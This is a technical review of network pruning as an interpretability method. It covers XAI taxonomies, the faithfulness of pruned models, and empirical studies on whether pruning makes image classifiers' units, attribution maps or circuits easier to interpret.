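Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found four ways of building a taxonomy. Some papers sort methods by how they extract information from a model, some by the kind of result they produce, and some along separate dimensions, such as local or global. The rest mix these approaches. The nearest category to pruning in the review is "architecture modification", from a paper by Arrieta and colleagues, who class it as post-hoc and model-specific. It covers methods that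 simplify a complex model by altering its architecture. Speith notes that such methods often produce a modified model for other explanation methods to work on, and may even lead to a model that people can read directly.

Pruning does not fall under "explanation by simplification" in these taxonomies, because the papers use this term for surrogates, which leave the original model unchanged. Speith considers the name misleading for this reason.

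### Forward and backward passes

*Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2022) proposed replacing the distinction between intrinsic and post-hoc methods with one between forward and backward methods, while keeping the distinction between local and global methods. A forward pass computes a network's output from its input. A backward pass starts from the output and works back through the layers, usually to compute gradients.

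Søgaard classifies methods as global or local, and as backward or forward, by the functions they contain. A method is global if it includes an inductive function, meaning one that fits some parameters by minimising an objective over the model and a sample of data, and local otherwise. A method is backward if it includes any backward pass, and forward otherwise.

He lists unstructured pruning, lottery tickets and attention-head pruning as global. His 2021 book, *Explainable Natural Language Processing*, also lists them as global, according to a review by Yatsko (2024), because all pruning methods change the set of model parameters. The book classes unstructured pruning as a backward method and attention-head pruning as a forward one, as Chrysostomou (2022) also reports in a review. It covers lottery tickets in the same chapter as unstructured pruning. In a third review, Zhang (2023) points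 out that researchers had not previously considered these pruning methods to be explanation methods for language models.

The forward-backward distinction doesn't divide pruning methods very naturally. Computing a weight's magnitude requires no forward or backward pass through the network, so if lottery ticket pruning is backward, that is because of the training before and after the mask is chosen. Michel and colleagues scored attention heads by gradients, which require a backward pass, so their version of head pruning should be backward by Søgaard's definition. Mozer and Smolensky's original relevance score is the change in error when a unit is deleted, which can be measured with only forward passes. The first-order score that Molchanov and colleagues used estimates much the same quantity but needs a backward pass, so it falls into a different category.

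The term "global" raises a similar problem. Deleting the smallest weights without retraining fits no new parameters and uses no data, so it would be local by the definition in Søgaard's paper. It seems more sensible to call it global, because the pruned network applies the same mask to every input, but that isn't the paper's criterion.

### Is there a line between intrinsic and post-hoc?

Søgaard's first argument against the older distinction is that some methods fall between its two sides. His example is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. Analysts usually train a probe after the network, but Søgaard asks whether a probe trained together with the network during the last epoch, the final pass through the network's training data, would be intrinsic or post-hoc. He also mentions a real method, TracIn, which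 estimates the influence of training examples from several checkpoints saved during training.

Some of the most common forms of pruning are borderline cases, so the distinction between intrinsic and post-hoc methods is less useful here than where most cases are clear. A gradient map for a finished network is post-hoc, and a decision tree limited to three splits is intrinsic. But if an engineer trains a network and then prunes and retrains it in eight rounds, the third deletion comes after three phases of training and before six more. Dynamic sparse training goes further and prunes the network while it is still learning. As pruning and training become more interleaved, there is no obvious point at which pruning stops being something done to a finished model and becomes a way of training one.

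He also argues that "post-hoc" has two meanings: after the model has made its prediction for a local method, and after training for a global one. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) uses the first meaning, defining a local post-hoc explanation as one that requires additional operations after the model has made a prediction. The survey classes attention scores as "self-explaining" because the model computes them while making the prediction.

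The term "post-hoc" is ambiguous, but using one meaning consistently removes the inconsistency. If it always means "after training", then a gradient map and a probe of a finished network are both post-hoc, and whether a method needs extra computation after each prediction is a separate question.

Finally, Søgaard compared how ten taxonomies classified the same methods. Six methods, none of them a pruning method, appeared in more than one taxonomy, and four of the six were classified inconsistently. Some of the disagreement concerned local versus global, the distinction he wanted to keep. LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's outputs around one input, is local in most taxonomies, but one lists it as both local and global. Speith found a comparable disagreement over two attribution methods, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. One paper classified DeepLIFT as perturbation-based and integrated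 gradients as gradient-based, while another put integrated gradients under perturbation and DeepLIFT with the methods that use the model's structure. These inconsistencies are a reason to define categories more carefully, but not a reason to drop the intrinsic versus post-hoc distinction in particular.

### Can a local explanation be unfaithful?

Søgaard concludes from his taxonomy that only global methods can be unfaithful. This matters for pruning because he treats all of it as global. He defines a method as faithful if its fitted part has a loss of zero, which means that it reproduces its target perfectly. In his account, local methods don't fit anything, so they can't be unfaithful. They read off a quantity, such as a gradient, which people can still misinterpret.

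A one-input function shows what this definition leaves out:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

At x = 2 the output is 1, and the gradient is 0 because a slightly larger or smaller x gives the same output. A gradient-based attribution map would therefore give x a score of zero. The gradient is correct, but the natural reading of the map, that x made no contribution, is wrong, because at x = 0 the output is 0. Räuker and colleagues make the general point that gradient-based explanations are only as valid as the local linear approximation behind them.

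Søgaard could say that this is a misinterpretation rather than a failure of faithfulness. Whether he is right depends on whether the explanation is the number itself or the claim people base on it. If an interpretability method is supposed to describe a model's computation, the claim is part of the explanation, and local methods can be unfaithful.

LIME is hard to classify even if we accept Søgaard's definition. He calls it a local method, but it works by fitting a linear model, which may match the network badly even close to the input it is meant to explain. It is reasonable to separate local from global methods by the data they need, since LIME needs only one example and some altered copies of it, while a global method needs a representative sample. But LIME's fit can still have a loss above zero, and so can that of a mask trained to preserve a single prediction.

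His definition is also too lenient for some global methods. Under zero ablation, h₁ alone gives the same four answers as the three-unit network, so a mask that keeps only h₁ counts as perfectly faithful if we measure loss by whether the answers agree. But that mask shows only one of the network's two copies of x₁, so it is an incomplete account of how the network produces its answers.

Søgaard also argues, more usefully for pruning, that a global method can at best be faithful up to some expected loss ε, and only for inputs from the same distribution as the sample it was fitted to. Suppose a mask chosen on photographs of dogs agrees with the full network on 97 of 100 new ones. We can expect it to disagree on roughly 3% of similar photographs, but the test gives us almost no information about how it would do on drawings of dogs, or on cats.

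### Four questions to ask about a use of pruning

Since the usual labels combine several properties, it is clearer to ask about each property separately:

1. When does the pruning happen?
2. What access to the model does it need?
3. Over which inputs does someone choose the mask?
4. Is the model that the explanation describes the one that runs?

The table gives the answers to these questions for five uses of sparsity, and for surrogates as a comparison. A *task mask* keeps the parts of a trained network that one task needs. The final layer of an image classifier turns the activations it receives into a score for each class. To make a *sparse final layer*, an engineer freezes all the earlier layers and fits a new final layer with a penalty on its weights, so that each class score depends on only a few units.

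| Method | When | Access needed | Inputs used to choose what remains | Does the model described run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning with retraining | After training, followed by more training | Weights and training data | None for choosing the mask; the training set for retraining | Yes, if the pruned network replaces the original |
| Sparse training | During training | Control of the training process | The training set | Yes |
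| Sparse final layer | After training the earlier layers, while fitting the last one | Activations that feed the last layer | The training set | Yes, if the new layer replaces the old one |
| Task mask | After training | Weights, and often gradients | Examples of the task | No, the full network runs |
| Mask for one input | After training | Weights, and often gradients | One input | No, the full network runs |
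| Surrogate | After training | Inputs and outputs only | A sample of inputs, or variations on one input | No, the original model runs |

The timing of pruning may not place it in a single category. *Ten Lessons We Have Learned in the New "Sparseland"* (2023), a handbook for researchers who work on sparse networks, allows for sparsity before, during or after training. In lottery ticket pruning, the mask is post-hoc for the trained network it comes from, but it constrains training when the network starts again from its original weights.

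Every use of pruning in the table is model-specific, though some need more access to the model than others. Even Mozer and Smolensky's score, which needs no gradients, requires the analyst to switch a unit off. Someone who can only send inputs to a model on a company's server can't do any of this. They can fit a surrogate and prune it, but that removes parts of the surrogate, not the original model.

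Søgaard objects to the term "model-specific" because what it covers may change as new architectures appear. He asks how to classify a method that works on all known models but not on all possible ones. Magnitude pruning raises this question, since it applies to practically any neural network. Stating what access a method needs avoids the problem, because deleting a weight requires access to the weights in any architecture.

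**Inputs.** The choice of inputs can change the mask completely, even if the network and the ablation method stay the same. In the three-unit network under mean ablation, the smallest set of units that preserves all four answers is h₁ and h₂. Now suppose that a researcher wants to preserve only the answer for the input (1, 1), which is "yes". If every unit is frozen at its mean, the output is

y = 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.1

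This is above 0.5, so the output is still "yes" and the smallest sufficient mask is empty. That result is correct for this one input but doesn't explain the decision, because the frozen network outputs "yes" for every input. The researcher would have noticed this with more varied inputs. A mask for a single input therefore needs a comparison with other inputs, or at least a stricter test than producing the same output.

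Most masks are the same for every input, but the handbook also mentions input-dynamic masks, which change with the input. If a network selects its own mask each time it runs, that mask describes the computation that actually took place for that input, whereas a mask that an analyst finds afterwards may not.

The question of **which model runs** separates methods that the other three questions would group together. A task mask and a pruned network may both contain 10% of the original weights, selected after training. But the task mask is a claim about a larger network, which still runs in full, while the pruned network can itself be deployed.

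These questions leave out how much of the model becomes readable. A sparse final layer may show which 10 units contribute to the score for "dog", but an analyst still has to work out what each unit detects, and the earlier layers are as complicated as before. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of research on the internals of neural networks, classifies methods separately by comprehensiveness, meaning whether they cover part of a model or all of it. It cautions that its classifications reflect general tendencies, and that some methods can be either partial or comprehensive depending on how researchers apply them. A sparse final layer is partial in this sense, even though it is global in the inputs it covers.

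### When the pruned network replaces the original

Suppose a bank trains a network, A, to help it decide on loans. Its engineers then delete 90% of the weights and retrain the rest to get a second network, B. The pruning is post-hoc in timing because it happens after A has been trained. If the bank then uses B for its loan decisions, someone who reads B's weights is reading the model behind those decisions. This description can be faithful even if B disagrees with A, because the bank no longer uses A.

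If the bank keeps using A and shows B to a regulator as an explanation, B stands in for A, much like a surrogate. If the two networks disagree on 4% of applicants, B can't explain A's decisions for 400 out of every 10,000. It may also be misleading about the other 9,600, since two networks can reach the same decision in different ways. B has the same weights in both situations, but people are trying to understand a different model in each.

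The label "intrinsic" normally combines a constraint during training with a model that people can read directly, as in a short decision tree. Pruning can separate the two, because engineers may choose the constraint only after training the dense network A and still get a usable model, B. During retraining, B's deleted weights stay at zero, which also constrains B's own training. This helps explain why Räuker and colleagues put pruning under intrinsic methods while Arrieta and colleagues put architecture modification under post-hoc ones. The pruning is post-hoc in relation to A, and B is a candidate for being intrinsically interpretable.

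It is no more than a candidate, because being able to run a model doesn't mean a person can understand how it works. Keeping 16.8% of the 1.6 million weights in the convolutional layer described earlier would leave about 270,000, still far too many for a person to follow from input to output. The pruned layer may be easier to analyse than the original, but that requires evidence.

Retraining is a serious complication if the aim is to understand A. The Gradient's *When BERT Plays The Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* describes subnetworks that pruning selected in the language model BERT. For most tasks, these could be retrained to nearly the full model's performance, but so could random subnetworks of the same size. A retrained subnetwork's success is therefore weak evidence that the original model relied on those parts. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*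 (2023) compares the two networks more directly, by checking whether explanations computed for pruned networks emphasise the same pixels and concepts as those for the original.

Freezing the weights removes this complication, but choosing a mask can still create an ability as well as find one. *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, cites a 2020 result by Ramanujan and colleagues, who started with random networks and only deleted weights that harmed performance on a task. The remaining subnetworks could do the task, although nobody had trained the original networks. To claim that a task mask describes the full network, a researcher also needs evidence that the full network uses the parts the mask keeps, for instance that it loses the ability when only those parts are removed.

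## Does pruning a trained network make it easier to interpret?

Several groups of researchers have tested whether pruning makes trained image networks easier to interpret. In most tests, individual units matched concepts that people have names for about as well after pruning as before. Light pruning sometimes made attribution maps slightly better at highlighting the right pixels. A recent study found that pruning did not simplify the computation behind each decision.

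### Do units match human concepts?

Frankle and Bau started with three hypotheses. Pruning might leave interpretability unchanged until the network begins to lose accuracy. It might improve interpretability, if unnecessary weights obscure a simpler function. Or it might reduce interpretability, because a network with fewer weights has to compress its concepts and may mix them together.

They used network dissection, a technique that Bau and others published in 2017. It compares a unit's activations with Broden, a set of images with pixel-level labels for colours, textures, objects and scenes. The procedure has four steps:

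1. Find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
2. Enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of each image and mark the pixels above that level.
3. For each concept, compute the overlap between the marked pixels and the pixels labelled with that concept.
4. Count the unit as interpretable if the overlap exceeds 0.05 for some concept.

The overlap is a ratio:

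overlap = (pixels both marked and labelled) / (pixels marked, labelled or both)

A threshold of 0.05 is low. Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, the label "dog" covers 3,000, and 200 pixels are in both. The overlap is 200/3,800, or about 0.053, so the unit counts as a dog detector even though 80% of the pixels it marks are not on dogs. Polysemantic units can pass too. If a unit marks 500 pixels on cats and 500 on cars, and cats cover 3,000 pixels, its overlap with "cat" is 500/3,500, or about 0.14. Network dissection therefore counts units that match at least one concept, which is a weaker condition than having only one meaning.

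Frankle and Bau dissected 2,048 units in the last group of layers of ResNet-50. They did this for three networks trained from different random starting weights. After each round of pruning they used a version of the lottery ticket procedure, which reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training. (They write that they removed the weights with the highest magnitudes, but this must be a slip for the lowest, since the papers they cite for the method delete the smallest weights.)

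In all three networks, the number of interpretable units and the number of different concepts they matched held steady until 16.8% of the weights remained, then gradually declined. Accuracy also began to fall at about this point, so the weights that the networks didn't need for accuracy seem to have been unnecessary for their concept detectors too. But pruning didn't increase the number of interpretable units. If superfluous weights had been hiding clean concept detectors, deleting more than four-fifths of the weights should have revealed some. In one run that Frankle and Bau broke down by type of concept, objects and scenes varied more under pruning than simpler concepts did, and were more likely to disappear when pruning became extreme.

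Individual units can change even when the total number of interpretable units stays steady. After 89% of the weights were pruned, nearly 80% of the units that had been interpretable in the original network were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept. That means about 56% of the originally interpretable units kept their concept, so over 40% of the labels given to those units would no longer hold in the pruned network.

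Frankle and Bau noted that removing whole filters instead of individual weights might give different results. For example, the percentage of interpretable units might rise if the removed filters had never been necessary. *Exploiting Kernel Sparsity and Entropy for Interpretable CNN Compression* (2019), by Yuchao Li and others, may be an example. Räuker and colleagues, who cite the study, report that the neurons left after compression were more interpretable and that performance changed only marginally.

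This finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the results for ResNet-50. If 40 of a layer's 100 units match a concept and compression deletes 30 of the other 60, the share of interpretable units rises from 40% to 57%, even though the remaining units haven't changed. That would save time for anyone examining every unit, but it wouldn't mean that pruning makes units clearer. Räuker and colleagues conclude that sparsity makes the relationships between neurons simpler to analyse but may not make individual neurons more interpretable. Besides Frankle and Bau, they cite a study of sparse attention that also found no evidence of more interpretable neurons.

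In a later experiment, *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, Von Rad and Seuffert (2024) pruned GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) by removing individual weights, whole filters, or a filter's input channels. Removing input channels cuts connections into the filter but keeps its output. They scored the results with a different measure, the Mechanistic Interpretability Score, which Zimmermann and colleagues designed to work without human judges. For each unit, the explanation is a set of images that activate it very strongly or very weakly. The score measures how well visual similarity to those images predicts whether other images activate the unit. A high score means that the examples make the unit's behaviour easy to predict.

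The correlation between this score and the pruning rate was 0.092, so a straight-line relationship would account for less than 1% of the variation. This correlation could miss a score that rises under light pruning and falls under heavy pruning, but it is evidence against a steady improvement. Accuracy did improve slightly. With 60% of its parameters removed and 50 more epochs of training, GoogLeNet classified 72.3% of the validation images correctly, compared with 72.1% for an unpruned copy given the same extra training.

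Von Rad and Seuffert found a more basic problem when they scored the interpretability of networks they had pruned but not retrained. Some of these networks got high scores even though they were right only 0.1% of the time, which is no better than guessing at random among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They suggest that a network can be both inaccurate and interpretable. For example, a network that mainly distinguishes colours would classify images very poorly, but it would be easy to predict which images activate its units.

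The consistently low scores in the final layer puzzled the researchers more. That layer has one unit per class, so the images that activate a unit most should mostly show its class, and the score should be high. In the three pruned networks they checked, the correlation between the accuracy for a class and the score of its unit was also below 0.09. So the Mechanistic Interpretability Score may be informative about what activates a unit, but we learn little from it about how the network reaches correct decisions.

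### Do attribution maps fall on the right pixels?

Many of the studies of attribution maps use Grad-CAM, a method for convolutional networks. It usually works on the last convolutional layer, where each channel *k* has a map of activations Aₖ. Grad-CAM first gives each channel a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score y with respect to that channel's activations. It then adds up the weighted maps:

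αₖ = average over all positions of ∂y/∂Aₖ

map = ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

If two channels have weights of 0.5 and −0.2 and activations of 4 and 5 at some position, the map's value there is 2 − 1 = 1. Enlarging the map to the size of the image gives a heat map of the regions that raised the score.

In *Less Is More*, Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge such maps. They trained VGG-16 further on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and pruned its convolutional layers to several compression rates. A rate of 2 keeps half the weights in those layers, and a rate of 32 keeps one in 32. They left the fully connected layers, which hold most of VGG-16's weights, unpruned. They then retrained each pruned network and gave workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk a total of 37,500 tasks.

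In one experiment, the workers saw an image with heat maps from two of the networks and rated which algorithm was more reasonable, on a scale from −2 to 2. Average scores across all comparisons barely differed, at −0.017 for the unpruned network and 0.007, −0.006 and 0.015 for the networks at rates 2, 4 and 8. Agreement between workers was only slightly above chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.086, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Their preferences were also inconsistent, since the network at rate 8 had the best overall score but did slightly worse than the one at rate 2 when workers compared the two directly.

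In another experiment, Merkle and colleagues gave workers a task with correct answers. They hid the 90% of pixels with the lowest importance scores in a map, and workers had to name the object from what was left.

| Compression rate | Correct answers | "I don't know" or "none of the above" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unpruned) | 85.84% | 9.80% |
| 2 | 86.40% | 8.96% |
| 4 | 82.08% | 12.56% |
| 8 | 81.20% | 13.44% |
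| 32 | 81.32% | 14.20% |

The network's own test accuracy also rose at rate 2, and Merkle and colleagues call this level of pruning a "sweet spot". But workers gave only 14 more correct answers out of 2,500, which could easily be chance. The fall of 94 correct answers at rate 4 is much less likely to be chance. The effect also varied by class. Workers' accuracy on dogs rose from 90.0% with the unpruned network to 97.2% at rate 8, while their accuracy on parachutes fell from 88.0% to 71.2% at rate 4.

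This experiment may not measure how well people understand the network. Workers can name an object if the visible pixels show it. If a network recognises chainsaws by the people holding them, a faithful map will show the person and workers will do badly. Merkle and colleagues describe a photograph of a chainsaw for which the unpruned network seemed to rely on the person's pose and a tree, and one of five workers gave the right answer. At rate 4 the map covered the chainsaw, and all five answered correctly. Pruning may have changed which parts of this photograph the network relied on without necessarily making its reasoning easier to follow.

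Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, compared attribution maps with outlines of the objects instead of asking workers. Their photographs came from VOC2012, a dataset that marks which pixels belong to each object. They used two metrics, relevance mass accuracy (RMA) and relevance rank accuracy (RRA):

RMA = (attribution inside the object) / (attribution in the whole image)

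RRA = (pixels inside the object among the K highest-scoring pixels) / K

K is the number of pixels in the object. Suppose an object covers 1,000 pixels, and a map gives those pixels 30 of its 50 points of attribution, so RMA is 0.6. If 700 of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels lie inside the object, RRA is 0.7. A few background pixels with extremely high attribution can lower RMA a lot but hardly affect RRA, which only counts pixels.

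Cassano and colleagues pruned two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and two vision transformers, ViT-B-32 and SwinV2. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. In each round, the researchers removed 20% of the weights, then continued training the surviving weights with the original learning rate schedule. Accuracy and the attribution metrics improved together at 15% sparsity for ResNet-18 and at 25.8% for ResNet-50. SwinV2 showed only a partial joint improvement, at 50% sparsity, because RMA got worse for one attribution method. ViT-B-32 showed no joint improvement at any sparsity tested.

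These gains appeared with light pruning, as in the VGG-16 experiment. But Cassano and colleagues tried many sparsity levels with several attribution methods and two metrics, so we should expect a few small peaks even if pruning has no real benefit. Training each network several times from different starting weights would show whether the peaks appear at the same sparsity levels each time.

The ResNets' attribution scores stayed level or rose even when heavier pruning reduced their accuracy. Cassano and colleagues suggest that pruning may make attributions clearer despite the worse performance. The scores may also have held up because the metrics are insensitive to classification mistakes. Cassano and colleagues show a photograph of a tench (a fish) that ResNet-50 classified as a sturgeon before pruning, then as a chameleon, and finally as a Komodo dragon. The maps increasingly emphasised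 the scaly texture and the pattern of a net. Attribution on the scales falls inside the fish, so the metrics count it as correct even if the network is using the scales as evidence for a lizard.

In *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*, Cassano and colleagues pruned a ResNet that classified birds and an Inception network that classified skin lesions. They removed 10% of the remaining weights in each of 15 rounds, which left about 21%. They report that the Grad-CAM maps became inconsistent from round to round and that the relevant pixels shifted from the object to the background. They compared the maps visually, without a score like RMA.

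A map that covers the object may still be unfaithful if the network based its decision on something else. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) tested faithfulness more directly in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* by deleting pixels in order of their supposed importance and measuring how fast accuracy fell. Deleting the pixels the network relies on should reduce accuracy the most. They used the lottery ticket procedure to prune up to 70% of the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on Imagenette. Its accuracy hardly changed, from 84.15% before pruning to 83.99% at 70%.

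The best amount of pruning depended on the attribution method. Maps made from plain gradients were most faithful with 20% of the weights removed. The faithfulness of integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a blank image to the actual one, changed little up to 20% pruning and peaked at 50–70%.

Suwal and colleagues also used the Gini index to measure how concentrated the maps were. The index is 0 if every pixel has the same score and approaches 1 as the attribution concentrates in a few pixels. Concentration peaked at about 10% pruning for plain gradients and 20% for integrated gradients, then levelled off. In their abstract, they claim that aggressive pruning reduces concentration, which is stronger than the levelling-off they report in the results. They do, however, describe noise returning to individual maps at 50% pruning and above.

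They then looked at the network's internal concepts with CRAFT, which cuts images of one class into crops and breaks down the network's activations on them into a few recurring patterns. For the class "parachute", the unpruned network's main concept was brightly coloured canopies against a clear sky. Pruning 10–20% of the weights largely preserved such concepts. From 30% onwards, parts of parachutes appeared together with unrelated textures and water scenes, and at 70% most of the concepts after the first were mixed or irrelevant.

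Integrated gradients did best on the faithfulness test at about the same pruning levels where the concepts were least coherent. Both results could be right, since a map may identify the pixels a network uses even if the network combines them in a confusing way. But Suwal and colleagues judged the concepts by eye and for only one class, so this is weak evidence about pruned networks in general.

### Does the computation become simpler?

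Following a decision through a network requires knowing how many parts of the network contributed to it. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, measured this in DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The main pruning method was Wanda, which scores a weight by its magnitude times the size of the activation it receives. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights and retrained the network to recover accuracy. As a control, Zhang retrained an unpruned copy in the same way.

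Pruning made the weights more modular. Zhang sorted the units of each MLP block into groups with strong connections within groups and weak ones between them. The modularity gap measures how much less connection weight crosses between groups in the real network than in copies with shuffled weights. It was 0.27 in the original network, 0.54 after 70% pruning and 1.03 after 90%. Most of the increase came from the positions of the deleted weights. When Zhang kept those positions fixed in the shuffled copies and shuffled only the surviving weights, the gap at 70% was 0.33.

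To test whether more modular weights go with simpler decisions, Zhang looked for the circuits behind 100 classes. A class circuit is a small set of nodes that can reproduce, under mean ablation, the network's decisions about whether an image belongs to the class. The 74,160 candidate nodes include the MLP units and the inputs and outputs of attention. Zhang found the circuits by training a mask with a penalty on the number of nodes kept.

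This kind of search can produce misleadingly small circuits for two reasons. The first is LayerNorm, a step in transformers that divides activations by a measure of their overall size. If that size is 4 in the full network but falls to 1 when most nodes are ablated, an activation of 2 comes out as 2 instead of 0.5, so a few surviving nodes can make up for the missing ones. Zhang prevented this by never dividing by less than the full network's value. The second is that a circuit can be smaller because it imitates its network less well, so Zhang trimmed the circuits for each class until they all matched their own networks' decisions equally well.

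With these precautions, the original network's circuits contained an average of 15.0% of the nodes, or about 11,100. In the four networks pruned with Wanda, the average was between 15.6% and 15.9%. Only 30 to 35 of the 100 classes in each pruned network had a smaller circuit than in the original. Pruning also didn't reduce the number of nodes that circuits for different classes shared.

The pruned circuits had far fewer weights, but they shrank only about as much as the network as a whole. They had about 3 times fewer weights at 70% sparsity and 9 times fewer at 90%, while the whole network had 3.3 times fewer and 10 times fewer.

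Zhang counts nodes because they are what a reader has to interpret. This may somewhat understate the benefit of pruning, since a node with 30 inputs is easier to explain than one with 100. But nobody could follow a circuit of 11,000 nodes step by step, so the pruned networks are still far from simulatable in Lipton's sense.

There is good evidence that the circuits contain what the network needs to recognize each class. Zhang pruned 70% of the weights without retraining, which reduced accuracy on American alligators from 92% to 48%. Restoring only the deleted weights inside the alligator circuit returned accuracy to 92%. Across all 100 classes, restoring the weights in a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage, measured by the log probability the network gave the right class. Restoring the same number of weights in other classes' circuits or among random nodes undid at most 42%.

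The exact sizes are less certain. When Zhang replaced the activations of ablated nodes with their activations on other images instead of their mean activations, one of the networks pruned to 90% no longer had clearly larger circuits than the original. But none of the alternative settings made the pruned circuits clearly smaller, so the evidence that pruning doesn't shrink circuits is stronger than the evidence that it slightly enlarges them.

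Zhang suggests that pruning comes too late to make the network easier to interpret, because it deletes weights from a computation that dense training has already organised. Training with sparse weights from the start may instead organise the computation around the sparsity. Language models trained that way have smaller circuits, but Zhang notes that nobody has yet tried the same comparison with this vision transformer.

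### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement arises because studies measure different things. A pruned network can keep its concept detectors and produce maps that highlight the right objects while its decisions involve as many nodes as before, so these results don't contradict one another. A measure may also improve because pruning has damaged the network.

Zhang used a common test of attribution maps that deletes pixels in order of importance and records how fast the network loses confidence. Pruned networks lost confidence faster, which normally means that the maps are better. But they also lost confidence faster when Zhang deleted pixels in random order, so they were simply more fragile. After 90% pruning, the maps' order had almost no advantage over random order. When Zhang fixed a random 10% of nodes at their mean values, the original network kept 76% of its accuracy, the networks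 pruned by 70% kept about half, and those pruned by 90% kept 1–2%. Suwal and colleagues' faithfulness test also treats a steep fall in accuracy as a good sign, so fragility could explain part of the improvement they found at 50–70% pruning.

ResNets had sweet spots and ViT-B-32 didn't, but Cassano and colleagues couldn't compare them on all the same maps because Grad-CAM produced poor visualisations for ViT-B-32. They left those results out and relied on integrated gradients and attention maps. Even closely related networks can respond differently to pruning. In Zhang's experiments, pruning made the most important units of DeiT-III slightly better at distinguishing classes than retraining alone did, but made those of DeiT-B, an earlier model from the same family, slightly worse.

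The way weights are removed may also matter. Demetriou, Sananikone and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on the Faithfulness of Feature Attribution Explanations*, pruned networks that perform several tasks on the same image, such as labelling its parts and estimating depth. To measure faithfulness, they masked regions in order of importance and recorded how much the predictions changed. Faithfulness was maintained until about 90% sparsity with unstructured pruning, but declined sooner when they removed whole filters or channels. However, they tested each type of pruning on a different architecture, which could explain some of the difference.

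At 95% sparsity, unstructured methods can give very different maps too. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) compares four pruning methods on medical images. With SNIP, the Grad-CAM maps stayed centred on the lesions and closely resembled those of the unpruned network, while GraSP gave broader, less focused maps. Under extreme sparsity, some maps degenerated because the gradients had collapsed. If every αₖ is close to zero, Grad-CAM's weighted sum is close to zero everywhere, even if the activations Aₖ are intact. A useless map from a heavily pruned network may therefore be a failure of Grad-CAM, and the network's features may be in better condition than the map suggests.

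Differences in retraining make the comparisons even harder. Frankle and Bau reset the weights to their values from near the start of training, so the pruned network could learn new representations. Merkle and colleagues, and Cassano and colleagues, continued from the trained weights, which makes the original representations more likely to survive. Frankle and Bau suggested comparing the two approaches, since either might be better for interpretability.

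Additional training alone can also change the maps. In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026), Grad-CAM maps became more concentrated as training progressed and accuracy rose. The effect was strong for VGG16, weaker for ResNet50 and slight for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. Merkle and colleagues retrained their pruned VGG-16 networks and compared them with the original, so some of the small improvement at rate 2 could come from the extra training.

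Zhang's unpruned control shows how much difference this can make. The first two rows of the table cover the units in the last block that matter most for each class, and the other two cover attribution maps. All three retrained networks received the same kind of retraining.

| Measure | Original | Retrained, unpruned | Pruned to 70% | Pruned to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well units separate one class from the others (higher is better, 0.5 is chance) | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
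| Spread of units' responses across classes (lower is more specific) | 3.23 | 3.40 | 3.39 | 3.80 |
| Advantage over random order when deleting pixels (higher is better) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Confidence regained when adding pixels in the map's order (higher is better) | 0.770 | 0.790 | 0.766 | 0.577 |

The score for how well units separate classes was 0.853 in the original network, 0.773 after retraining alone, and 0.791 after retraining and pruning to 70%. Pruning therefore raised the score slightly, but a researcher who compared the pruned network only with the original would conclude that pruning had lowered it. In 10 of Zhang's 14 comparisons on units, learned features and attribution maps, retraining had at least as large an effect as pruning to 70%. Without an unpruned network that has had the same retraining, a researcher can't tell whether pruning or retraining changed the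 result.

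## What can removing filters reveal about an image classifier?

Removing part of a network can also serve as an experiment on the original. If a classifier gets worse at recognising lobsters without a certain filter, that filter probably helped it recognise them. Researchers can learn this even if the pruned network is no easier to interpret. They can use such experiments to find which filters a whole network can work without, which connections one filter's responses depend on, or which channels a single prediction depends on.

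### Which filters a network can spare

Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2021), in *Structural Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks with Applications in Interpretability*, score a filter by how much accuracy the network loses without it, which they call the classification accuracy reduction (CAR). CAR is Mozer and Smolensky's relevance score with accuracy in place of error.

Abbasi-Asl and Yu's greedy method computes CAR for every filter in a layer, deletes the filter with the lowest score, and then recomputes the scores for the smaller network. One round took about 45 minutes for the first layer of AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers, so all 96 filters in that layer would take 72 hours. They chose which filters to delete using half of the test images and measured the final accuracy on the other half.

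The full AlexNet classified 57% of images correctly. The table shows how many filters were left in each layer when only that layer was compressed and accuracy was allowed to fall to 54%.

| Layer | Filters in the original | Left without retraining | Left with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 82 | 58 |
| 2 | 256 | 189 | 153 |
| 3 | 384 | 287 | 214 |
| 4 | 384 | 279 | 225 |
| 5 | 256 | 171 | 176 |

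Without retraining, CAR removed more filters than a method based on the size of the weights. In layer 5, for example, it left 171 filters, compared with 220 for the best weight-based method. Removing half the filters in the first layer of ResNet-50 lowered the network's accuracy from 75% to 72% after retraining.

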